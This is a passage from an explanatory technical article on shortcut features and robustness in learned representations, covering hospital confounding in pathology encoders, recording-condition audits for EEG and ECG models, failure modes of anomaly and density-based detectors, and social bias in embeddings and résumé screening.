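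The PathoROB benchmark extends this work to 20 encoders, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, found robustness deficits in all 20. Its main measure, the robustness index, uses each image patch's k nearest neighbours in the representation. Let SO be the number of neighbours with the same tissue class from another hospital, and OS the number with another tissue class from the same hospital, both added up over all patches. The index is

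RI = SO / (SO + OS).

An index of 1 means that biology determines which patches are close together, and 0 means that the hospital does. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports indices from 0.463 to 0.877 across the 20 encoders, with higher scores for those trained on more data. As one consequence, BIFOLD describes a model that confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

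Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out a weakness of the index. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node patches from two hospitals, only 10–46% of patches contribute to it, depending on the encoder, because the rest have neither kind of neighbour among their k nearest. Their alternative, CRoMa, gives every patch a score. Let d_SO be the average distance from a patch to its five nearest SO neighbours, wherever they are, and d_OS the same for OS neighbours. Then

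CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

A score of 0.20 means that the wrong tissue from the same hospital is 1.5 times as far away as the right tissue from another hospital, and a negative score means that the wrong tissue is closer. The table shows results on Camelyon for four of the 20 pathology encoders and for DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs. The accuracies are for a classifier that gives each patch the majority label of its nearest neighbours.

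| Encoder | Accuracy for tissue | Accuracy for hospital | Median CRoMa | Patches with CRoMa at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish them. DINOv2-B is the worst at recognising tumours but has a higher median CRoMa than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders. Training on pathology slides thus made the encoders better at recognising tumours, but in many cases it also made their output reflect more strongly which hospital a slide came from.

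The training objective may matter too. BIFOLD reports that models that combine images with text, such as CONCH, did particularly well on PathoROB. The same kind of training made CLIP sensitive to logos, but it likely helped here because captions of tissue images describe the disease and rarely mention the shade of the stain.

Both measures predict failures in downstream classifiers, at least under test conditions. Grisi and colleagues used a PathoROB procedure to train linear classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were at first unrelated and then increasingly correlated, until the hospital alone was enough to predict the diagnosis. Encoders with a higher median CRoMa tended to lose less accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets for hospitals in the training data, and 0.64 to 0.85 for unseen hospitals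 or cohorts.

The robustness index did about as well in the comparison on familiar hospitals, with values of 0.86 to 0.92. Even simple accuracy at predicting the hospital ranked the encoders in almost exactly the reverse order of CRoMa. CRoMa therefore adds little to the older measures for choosing between encoders. It is more useful for finding vulnerable patches, which all 20 encoders had. Neither CRoMa nor the robustness index can detect an unrecorded confounder, because both require a label for it.

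*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* reports more encouraging results from varying the stain and scanner for a rare type of tumour. Several encoders, including TITAN, performed well despite the changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different stains. Yet in the tests by Grisi and colleagues, classifiers built on TITAN lost an average of 18.9% of their above-chance accuracy over the range of correlations. The results are compatible if performance depends on whether the training labels are correlated with the stain, because a few varied slides weaken that correlation.

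### Recording conditions in heart and brain data

A classifier can ignore information that its encoder retains, so showing that the hospital or device is recoverable from a representation doesn't show that the classifier uses it. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the classifier does. It audits encoders for electroencephalograms (EEGs) and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the activity of the brain and the heart.

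After measuring how easily the recording conditions can be recovered, the auditor trains two classifiers on the same frozen encoder. One, the exposed classifier, learns from data in which the recording device is correlated with the diagnosis. The other, the control, learns from the same data with weights that remove the correlation. The auditor then reweights the test records, first to match the original correlation and then to reverse it. If D is the drop in a classifier's performance between these two tests, the excess vulnerability is

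G = D(exposed) − D(control).

Performance here is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If G is clearly above zero, the auditor removes the directions in the representation that encode the recording conditions. The auditor certifies this remedy only if it reduces G more than removing random directions does and lowers ordinary performance by no more than a limit set in advance.

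To create a test with a known answer, Mussabayeva and colleagues used EEG recordings in three versions that differ only in the reference electrode, and deliberately linked the electrode to the diagnosis. Across ten encoders, G averaged 0.20 to 0.22. Switching to another version of the same recording changed the exposed classifier's decision for 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control. Removing two directions brought G close to zero and barely changed ordinary performance. Half of the encoders were trained only on the labelled task, and they were nearly as vulnerable as those that also learned to reconstruct the signal.

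On real ECG data from two devices, the encoder ECGFounder had a G of 0.023, and removing one direction eliminated 91% of it. Another encoder, CLEF-Small, had a G of 0.060, but removing a direction reduced its AUROC by 0.039. This was well over the audit's limit of 0.01, so the remedy was rejected. The two devices also recorded different patients in different periods. A classifier given only age, sex and recording year scored 0.061, so these scores measure reliance on who was recorded as well as on the device.

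The device was easier to recover from ECGFounder than from CLEF-Small, although CLEF-Small was more than twice as vulnerable. Mussabayeva and colleagues compared five training objectives and several ready-made encoders on data from new sites or settings. Encoders that retained more about the recording conditions tended to perform worse in one EEG dataset, but they tended to do better in an ECG dataset.

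The pathology tests, in which accuracy at identifying the hospital was an excellent guide, created the shortcut on purpose. Performance at a new site also depends on many other changes, so the two results need not conflict. The comparison of ECGFounder with CLEF-Small is a closer parallel. Two encoders are enough to show that the rule has exceptions, but not how common they are.

### Would labels have prevented it?

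Supervised models can also rely on the wrong features. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* describes an audit in which University of Washington researchers examined hundreds of models for reliance on confounders such as arrows on the image.

There is also a good argument that unsupervised training should do better than supervised training. If two features predict the label equally well, a supervised model needs only one of them, and it tends to learn the simpler one. An unsupervised objective rewards a fuller description of the input. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* by training both kinds of encoder on data with a shortcut, then evaluating them on data where the shortcut no longer worked.

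In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photo. During training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a plane, but in testing the pairs were random and the task was to identify the photo. In another test, each of three shapes had its own colour during training. The researchers also refitted the final classifier on a small amount of data without the shortcut. The table shows accuracy before and after refitting. The figure before refitting is the reported accuracy minus the reported gain. The self-supervised figures are averages over three methods.

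| Test (accuracy, %) | Supervised, before | Supervised, after | Self-supervised, before | Self-supervised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and photos | 50.7 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 86.1 |
| Coloured shapes | 33.3 | 44.0 | 33.4 | 82.7 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 79.4 | 86.8 | 81.0 | 89.8 |
| The same, with hospital tied to diagnosis in training | 67.5 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 80.9 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 28.7 | 35.6 | 22.3 | 29.6 |

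On the two artificial tests, supervised and self-supervised models both performed at chance before refitting. The self-supervised encoders had kept the useful feature, but the classifiers built on them did not use it. Self-supervision helped only after refitting on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The tissue test with a shortcut is better evidence for self-supervision, because the self-supervised encoder was 9 points ahead even before refitting. On satellite images, the supervised encoder did better both before and after refitting.

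More recent results are also mixed. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) found that self-supervised pretraining on the task's own images helps when many of the labels are wrong, especially at high error rates. This makes sense because the encoder is trained before any of the bad labels are used. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) corrupted the images instead of the labels and found that supervised training was more robust. SimCLR's accuracy on small images fell from about 80% to 40% under some corruptions, while the supervised model stayed fairly stable under fog and frost. Clean labels still indicate which parts of a degraded image matter, but SimCLR trains without labels and relies only on its crops and colour changes.

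So unsupervised training is better when the labels are unreliable or tied to a shortcut, if its objective preserves the features the decision needs. It is a poor choice when the objective favours the shortcut, as CLIP's did with the logos.

### Repairing the encoder or each classifier

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP directly by removing the feature maps in an early layer that reacted most strongly to text. A feature map is a grid of neuron outputs that respond to one kind of pattern. With five maps removed, accuracy on trucks was almost the same without the logo (85.2%) as with it (85.0%). Removing 20 maps reduced both figures to 81.2%. The team reports this repair only for the truck task, so it is unclear whether it would fix the COVID-19 classifier.

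They argue for repairing the encoder because otherwise every new classifier needs its own correction, and a flawed encoder can stay in use for a long time when retraining is expensive. BIFOLD calls such encoders a "single point of failure". *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) provides some support for this from tests with deliberate attacks on images. Encoders that lost more accuracy under attack on ImageNet also tended to lose more when used with linear classifiers on other tasks, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.94.

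Brief further training can make pathology encoders rely less on the wrong features. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance across pathology foundation models* (2026) reports that such training raised the robustness index of every encoder tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366. Most of the improved scores approached 0.9, but the representations separated tissue classes slightly less well.

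But a feature that misleads one classifier may be essential to another. A company that uses CLIP to sort scanned documents would want to keep the model's sensitivity to text. CLEF-Small shows that useful and misleading information can lie in the same direction. In such cases it is safer to leave the encoder alone and refit the classifier on data without the shortcut, which worked well for Shi and colleagues. Refitting can only use information the encoder has kept, so it would not help much if training had suppressed the information about the fish.

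The invented insurer could refit its cost model, because it eventually learns what each claim cost. Its anomaly detector has no trained classifier to refit, and any feature that the encoder amplifies counts for more in the distances used to compute the score. If the encoder is sensitive to the layout of each branch's claim form, the detector could send investigators most of the honest claims from a branch that introduces a new form. The insurer would have to correct this in the encoder or add a step between the encoder and the detector.

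## Anomaly detectors that miss the cases they are meant to catch

A new claim form adds an irrelevant difference to the insurer's data, which raises anomaly scores and causes false alarms. If an irrelevant difference disappears from the data instead, scores fall, and the detector starts to miss cases it used to catch.

### From a score to a decision

Distance-based detectors reduce an input x to a single score, its distance from the training examples, while density models use −log p(x) as the score. The pipeline flags x if the score exceeds a threshold t.

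Developers can choose t without labels. They might score some ordinary inputs that the detector hasn't trained on, then set t so that only 2% of the scores exceed it. This keeps the false positive rate at about 2% as long as ordinary inputs stay the same. The false negative rate depends on how harmful cases score, and developers may have no harmful cases to test.

They can't easily guess it either, because unusual and harmful are different properties. If the insurer knew the distributions of honest and fraudulent claims, it would do best to rank claims by the ratio p(x | fraud) / p(x | honest). An anomaly score ranks them roughly by 1 / p(x | honest). The two rankings agree if fraud is equally likely to take any form, but in practice some forms are more common than others.

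Suppose a ring of fraudsters submitted 200 nearly identical whiplash claims last year and the insurer paid them all. This year's copies have close neighbours in the training data, so the detector scores them as ordinary. An honest claim for a rare tropical disease gets a high anomaly score. Members of small social groups may also get high scores more often than other people.

### How better image resizing hid defects

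Kauffmann and colleagues tested what happens to factory inspection when irrelevant detail disappears. Their pixel-by-pixel detector, D2Neighbors, gives an image x the score

o(x) = −(1/γ) ln[ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²) ],

where u₁, …, u_N are the training images. This is a soft minimum of the squared distances, and a larger γ brings it closer to the true minimum.

The team kept the five MVTec-AD products on which D2Neighbors did well, with an F1 score of at least about 0.9 on each: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. F1 combines both kinds of error in one number, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of defects caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of defects missed.

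The team then simulated a harmless-looking software update by changing how it shrank the images. It replaced a fast method, which copies the nearest original pixel, with a better one that blends neighbouring pixels and so removes grain. The average F1 of D2Neighbors fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and its false negative rate rose from 4% to 26%.

| Detector (average F1) | Original resizing | Better resizing | With blur, original resizing | With blur, better resizing |
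|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind BiLRP, to divide each anomaly score among the pixels. Most of the score came from the real defect, but a substantial part came from the background. They then divided the score by spatial frequency as well. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns v₁, v₂, …, which range from slow changes in brightness to the finest grain. Because these patterns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1,

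‖x − uⱼ‖² = Σₖ (vₖ · (x − uⱼ))².

Each frequency therefore contributes its own share of the distance, and the transform does not change the detector's output. The background contributed mostly at high frequencies, through fine details such as the individual hairs of a toothbrush or specks on a pill. The defects appeared mainly at middle frequencies.

Less grain in new images lowers every score, so the detector misses more defects. Suppose grain adds an independent random error with variance σ² to every pixel. The squared difference between two grainy images then includes an average of 2σ² per pixel from grain, σ² from each image. If the new image is smooth, only the training image's σ² remains. Say that grain at first adds 8 units to every score, a defect adds 4, and the threshold is 10. A flawless product scores 8 and a defective one scores 12. After the update they score 4 and 8, so the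 defective product passes inspection.

In this invented case, lowering the threshold to 6 would solve the problem. But the factory would first have to notice that its scores had fallen, and it could easily take the drop in alarms as a sign of fewer defects.

The results for the D2Neighbors variants fit this explanation. A hundred pixel differences of 0.1 add up to 10, but their squares add up to only 1, the same as a single difference of 1. The variant that uses absolute differences therefore gives widespread grain the most weight, and its performance fell the most. On capsules, its F1 dropped from 0.91 to 0.45.

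PatchCore is a more sophisticated detector, which compares small patches instead of whole images. A pretrained network computes features hₖ(x) for each patch k, and the score is

o(x) = maxₖ minⱼ ‖hₖ(x) − uⱼ‖,

where the uⱼ are now stored patch features from flawless products. Only the strangest patch counts, so a little grain everywhere can't add up. PatchCore still fell from 0.92 to 0.85, mostly because of toothbrushes, where it dropped from 0.89 to 0.64. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the smoothing weakened the thin bent hairs that mark a defective brush, and that the pretrained features then lost them altogether. If so, a new threshold would not bring them back.

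Blurring every image slightly, in both training and use, restored the performance of all four detectors and even improved PatchCore on the original images. This works because most defects in these five products are larger than the grain. In a factory that inspects for hairline scratches, the blur could remove the scratches too.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, 2020) proposed combining several detectors so that their structural weaknesses cancel out. That would have helped less here, because all four detectors shared the same weakness.

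The 26% miss rate isn't an estimate for real factories, because the team chose the products for their high initial scores and the effect varied widely between them. Scores fell from 0.92 to 0.91 for pills and from 0.93 to 0.67 for wood. Better evidence is scarce because, as *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) points out, industrial inspection lacks comprehensive datasets with real defects.

Other changes raise anomaly scores. *NFAD* (2026) describes how new lighting, backgrounds, viewpoints or camera settings move flawless products away from the learned normal range and cause false alarms. Its method alters images without changing their content, estimates the directions in which the features move, and removes those directions. Like the blur, this needs no labelled defects, but someone must decide which alterations are irrelevant.

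### The same miss rates in insurance

Suppose the invented insurer's detector had the same error rates as D2Neighbors, and 2% of honest claims exceeded its threshold. The detector would miss 40 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims each month before the change and 260 after it.

| Month (invented) | Fraud caught | Fraud missed | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
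| Before the change | 960 | 40 | 1,980 | 33% |
| After, 2% of honest claims flagged | 740 | 260 | 1,980 | 27% |
| After, 1% of honest claims flagged | 740 | 260 | 990 | 43% |

Even with the good detector, two in three flagged claims are honest, again because honest claims are so much more common than fraudulent ones. For half of the flagged claims to be fraudulent, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of honest claims.

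The last row of the table is the most worrying. When all scores fall, fewer honest claims cross the threshold too. Investigators would open fewer files and find fraud in a larger share of them, so their figures would improve while the insurer paid more than six times as many undetected fraudulent claims.

### Foreign images with high density

Screening inputs with a density model works only if the model assigns low density to unfamiliar images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that these models can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to their training data.

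"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports tests of Glow, a model that computes exact densities. Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles, and then tested on new CIFAR-10 photos and on pictures of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. The new photos averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Because each image has 3,072 values, the density of a typical house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than that of a typical photo. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher density than new pictures of clothing (1.83 bits per dimension against 2.96), and two other types of density model behaved in the same way.

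A threshold that rejects low densities would therefore let the house numbers through. By contrast, a model trained on house numbers gives the photos a lower density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the foreign data is simpler than the training data. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), other researchers have argued that low-level features, which are similar across collections, dominate the density, so what the picture shows has little effect on it.

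The geometry of high dimensions helps explain this. A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction has its highest density at the centre. But the squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each 1 on average, so it is close to 1,000. About 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the centre. The density at the centre is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, times higher than at a typical sample, yet the distribution practically never produces a point near the centre because there is far more volume further out.

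*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Gaussian distribution over images, centred on a plain grey one. The grey image has the highest probability density, but every sample looks like noise, so a detector that flags only low-density inputs would miss the grey image.

Now suppose that foreign data comes from a Gaussian with the same centre and half the spread. Its samples lie about 15.8 from the centre, so they look nothing like the training data, but the model gives them a higher density. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, use an identity that explains when this happens. For a perfect model of the training distribution P and foreign data from Q,

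average log p under P − average log p under Q = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL measures how different Q is from P, and the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. In the example, KL is 318, but the entropy of Q is 693 lower than that of P, so KL minus this entropy gap is −375. The foreign data is very different from P, but its greater concentration has a larger effect.

### A perfect density model can still fail

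Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that training better models can't fully solve the problem of missed anomalies, because a density depends on how somebody chose to record the data.

Take a measurement x that follows a standard normal distribution. The density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3, so a detector would rate 3 as 90 times less typical. Now record u = F(x) instead, where F is the cumulative distribution function, the proportion of the population at or below x. No information is lost, since every u corresponds to exactly one x. Changing the variable divides the density by the slope of the mapping, and the slope of F at x is p(x):

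p(u) = p(x) / F′(x) = p(x) / p(x) = 1.

The value 0 becomes 0.5 and the value 3 becomes 0.9987. Every point now has density 1, so a density threshold cannot separate them. Le Lan and Dinh extend this to many dimensions. They also prove that a suitable invertible recoding can give the points almost any densities, including densities that reverse the original ranking.

Even ordinary choices about how to record insurance claims can reverse an anomaly detector's ranking. Suppose the natural logarithm of the claim amount follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the median claim is $2,000. If the insurer's density model uses logarithms, an $8,000 claim has a density 5.4 times that of a $200 claim. If it uses dollars, the density at each amount is divided by that amount, and the $200 claim has a density 7.4 times that of the $8,000 claim. Both models fit the claims perfectly, but the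 $200 claim is more unusual under the first and the $8,000 claim is more unusual under the second.

Using raw pixels as the input also affects which cases a detector flags. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image in which a few white pixels stand out against many shades of near-black. The white pixels all have nearly the same value, whereas the dark ones are spread over a range of colours 1,000 times as large. If about one pixel in 1,000 is white, the two groups have the same density. A density detector would miss the white pixels and flag only a particular shade of dark grey.

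The argument depends on the debatable principle that an ideal detector should give the same answer under any invertible recoding. An analyst who uses dollars instead of logarithms may have good reasons to think dollars capture what matters. Le Lan and Dinh would accept such reasons, and want analysts to state them. Their proof also doesn't show that density scores usually fail in practice.

### Checking for typical densities

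Nalisnick and colleagues responded to the problem with house numbers by testing whether a density is typical instead of whether it is high. Their typicality test takes a batch of M inputs and flags it if

| (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε,

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. They set ε by drawing many batches from held-out ordinary data and seeing how much the average varies. The test would catch both the centre of the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian and the data with half the spread, since their densities are far too high.

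For the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of ordinary batches. Testing in batches suits a hospital that has replaced its scanner, because every input changes at once, but it is much less useful for finding a single strange claim among thousands of ordinary ones.

The test also misses foreign data whose densities are typical. In the Gaussian example, a point with 31.6 in its first coordinate and 0 in the other 999 passes, although a value 31.6 standard deviations from the mean is practically impossible. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem with real images. When they trained Glow on celebrity photos, the densities of CIFAR photos overlapped so closely with those of the celebrity photos that no threshold could have separated them.

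### Comparing with a background

A likelihood ratio, p(x) / p_bg(x), compares the model's density with that of a second model of some background. Recoding the variable doesn't change this ratio, because it divides both densities by the same slope, which cancels. The dollar and logarithm models would therefore give the same ratio.

The background is hard to choose because it is a guess about how anomalies are distributed. A plain density score amounts to assuming that they are distributed uniformly. Researchers have used models of deliberately corrupted data, and even file compression. *The Signal in the Noise* describes a correction that uses an image's size as a PNG file to counteract the advantage of simple images. One can interpret this correction as a likelihood ratio. An insurer would need a background that resembles fraud, but choosing one requires the knowledge it lacked at the start.

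### Borrowing features from a pretrained encoder

The third approach measures distances between representations. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, took frozen encoders and computed the Mahalanobis distance

s(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the representation of the input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the representations of ordinary data. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in a direction that normally varies little. The table gives the AUROC for telling foreign images from ordinary ones. Barkley and colleagues copied the figures for the two older methods from earlier work.

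| Method (AUROC) | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Average of six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.548 | 0.759 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.064 | 0.520 | 0.368 |
| Mahalanobis distance, small DINOv3 encoder | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.977 |
| Mahalanobis distance, large DINOv3 encoder | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 |

The likelihood ratio looks worse than guessing in this row, but the figure may not reflect how well the method performs with a well-chosen background, because Kim and colleagues cite the same 0.064 for a plain density test with Glow on the same pair.

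The pretrained features are the best of these options. The improvement is especially large on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photos of other objects. The quality of the encoder mattered more than the choice of detector. Barkley and colleagues tried a more elaborate detector on the same features, and with the largest encoder it did no better than the Mahalanobis distance. On two harder collections, chosen to resemble the ordinary images, the large encoder scored 0.865 and 0.908, while the small one scored 0.714 and 0.700.

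An anomaly detector that relies on an encoder's features may miss anomalies because the encoder has discarded the relevant feature. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from the training images in the classifier's feature space. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task didn't require distinguishing cats from dogs. They also found that the features most useful for detecting one out-of-distribution dataset made detection of others worse, so developers can't choose the right features in advance.

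Those features came from supervised training, which rewards only features that separate the labelled classes. A broad self-supervised encoder should keep more information, as the DINOv3 results suggest. But unsupervised training can suppress features too, as shown by the contrastive encoders that responded to people instead of fish. PatchCore's problems with toothbrushes also show that pretrained features don't guarantee robustness.

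### Tables of data are easier than images

Most of the evidence against density models comes from images, but an insurer's claims data is mostly tabular. Kim and colleagues compared a plain density score with 13 other detectors on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark. The density score had the best average AUROC, 0.858, and also beat the typicality test. It scored below 0.5 only on the yeast dataset, where most of the other detectors did too.

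They attribute the difference from images to tables usually having fewer columns than an image has pixel values, and to those columns being less correlated. To test the effect of dimension, they reduced images to fewer components. For a model trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. That is still worse than chance, so low dimension can be only part of the explanation.

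This is strong evidence that the insurer needn't rule out a density model. However, the benchmark conditions were easier than the insurer's. The team trained every detector only on cases known to be normal, and used the labels to choose settings that worked well on average across the datasets. The insurer's past claims include undetected fraud, such as the 200 whiplash claims, and it has few labels to help it choose settings.

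When fraud is rare, a detector with an AUROC of 0.858 can miss most of it and still flag mostly honest claims. If the scores of honest and fraudulent claims follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 2% of honest claims catches only about 29% of fraudulent ones. The insurer would miss roughly 700 of its 1,000 fraudulent claims, and only about one in eight flagged claims would be fraudulent.

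## Social bias carried by embeddings and clusters

The training that makes some encoders sensitive to hospitals and logos can also make them sensitive to gender and race, because the text and photographs people produce contain patterns related to both. A pipeline that ranks people by embedding distance can then treat them unequally, even though nobody gave it a rule about gender or race.

### From word counts to distances

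GloVe, an early and widely used method for embedding words, shows how this happens. It counts how often two words i and j appear near each other in a large body of text, then fits vectors u and v and constants b and c so that

uᵢ · vⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ,

where Xᵢⱼ is the count. Writing this equation for "nurse" with "she" and again with "he", and subtracting, gives

u(nurse) · [v(she) − v(he)] ≈ log [X(nurse, she) / X(nurse, he)] + a constant.

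The constant is the same for every word, so it cancels when two words are compared. In an invented text, "nurse" appears near "she" 800 times and near "he" 200 times, while "engineer" appears near "she" 100 times and near "he" 900 times. The vector for "nurse" must then score ln 4 − ln(1/9), or about 3.6, higher than the vector for "engineer" in the direction from "he" to "she". Vectors that left out this difference would fit the counts less well, so the difference is not a malfunction.

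Contrastive image encoders learn from co-occurrence too. If many photos of kitchens include a woman, one crop of a photo will often show the woman and another will show the stove, and training makes the two crops' representations more similar.

A threshold can turn a small difference in distance into a large difference in treatment. Suppose the match scores of two equally qualified groups follow bell curves of equal width, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A threshold that selects half of the favoured group selects 42% of the other, a ratio of 0.84. If the threshold selects only 10% of the favoured group, it selects 6.9% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.69. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, ratios below 0.8 are suspect, so the same encoder could pass the test or fail it depending on the length of the shortlist.

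### Association tests

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the standard way to measure such patterns in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published in 2017. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair concepts. The embedding version uses two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives the example of "programmer" and "engineer" against "nurse" and "teacher", with "he" and "man" against "she" and "woman". The association of a single word w is

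s(w, A, B) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B,

where cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. The effect size is

d = [average s over X − average s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

To test significance, the analyst shuffles the target words between X and Y many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

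Caliskan and colleagues replicated a range of human biases this way, including preferences for flowers over insects and for European American over African American names. They also found that the gender associations of 50 occupation names correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in those occupations. The test therefore partly reflects accurate workforce statistics, but these are poor evidence of whether a particular woman can do a particular job.

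*Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) applied the test to images by replacing the words with sets of pictures. It replicated eight biases known from social psychology, including racial and gender biases, in encoders trained without labels. Choosing the encoder with the best benchmark results is unlikely to avoid these biases, because *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) found that models that combine images and text, such as CLIP, tend to perform better when they show more bias on association tests.

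Association tests cover only the groups that somebody thought to list. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) points out that an expert from the United States may not think to test for caste and proposes an algorithm that searches for biased groups of names automatically.

Measures based on raw similarity can also mislead. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after re-centring them by subtracting their average, (10, 0), it is −1. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026), who works at the staffing company Randstad, found this problem in an audit of six text encoders for job matching. Yadav measured how similar men's and women's biographies were within each profession. One kind of further training reduced the average similarity from 0.776 to 0.599, which looks like a large increase in bias, but the difference was unstable after re-centring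 and sometimes changed sign. A second benchmark, made up of stereotyped sentences, supported the finding only in some categories.

### Résumé screening with text encoders

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, studied résumé screening, a task closer to a decision. They took 554 public résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and put names at the top of the résumés. They used 20 first names each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, always with the surname Williams. Three encoders built on the language model Mistral-7B turned the documents into vectors. For each job description, Wilson and Caliskan selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity. They then used chi-square tests to check whether the groups appeared equally often, running 27 tests per comparison,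 one for each pairing of encoder and occupation.

| Comparison (share of tests) | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
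| White and Black names, equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

These percentages are shares of tests and don't measure how much less often the encoders selected Black men. They are easy to misread. Even Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, describe résumés with Black men's names as selected "0% of the time" against those with White men's. In a test with 10,000 selections, a split of 5,100 to 4,900 would count as a significant preference, although its ratio of 0.96 satisfies the four-fifths rule. The selections also aren't independent, because the same résumés and names recur many times, and this can badly distort a test. Yadav shows that treating hundreds of millions of overlapping pairs as independent made a difference of 0.0046 in average similarity look overwhelmingly significant.

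In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black men's names, to match the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the preference reversed (last row of the table). The encoders seem to respond partly to how often a name appears in text. This doesn't help applicants much, because an employer screening a real pool will mostly see names in their usual proportions.

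### Replications on newer models

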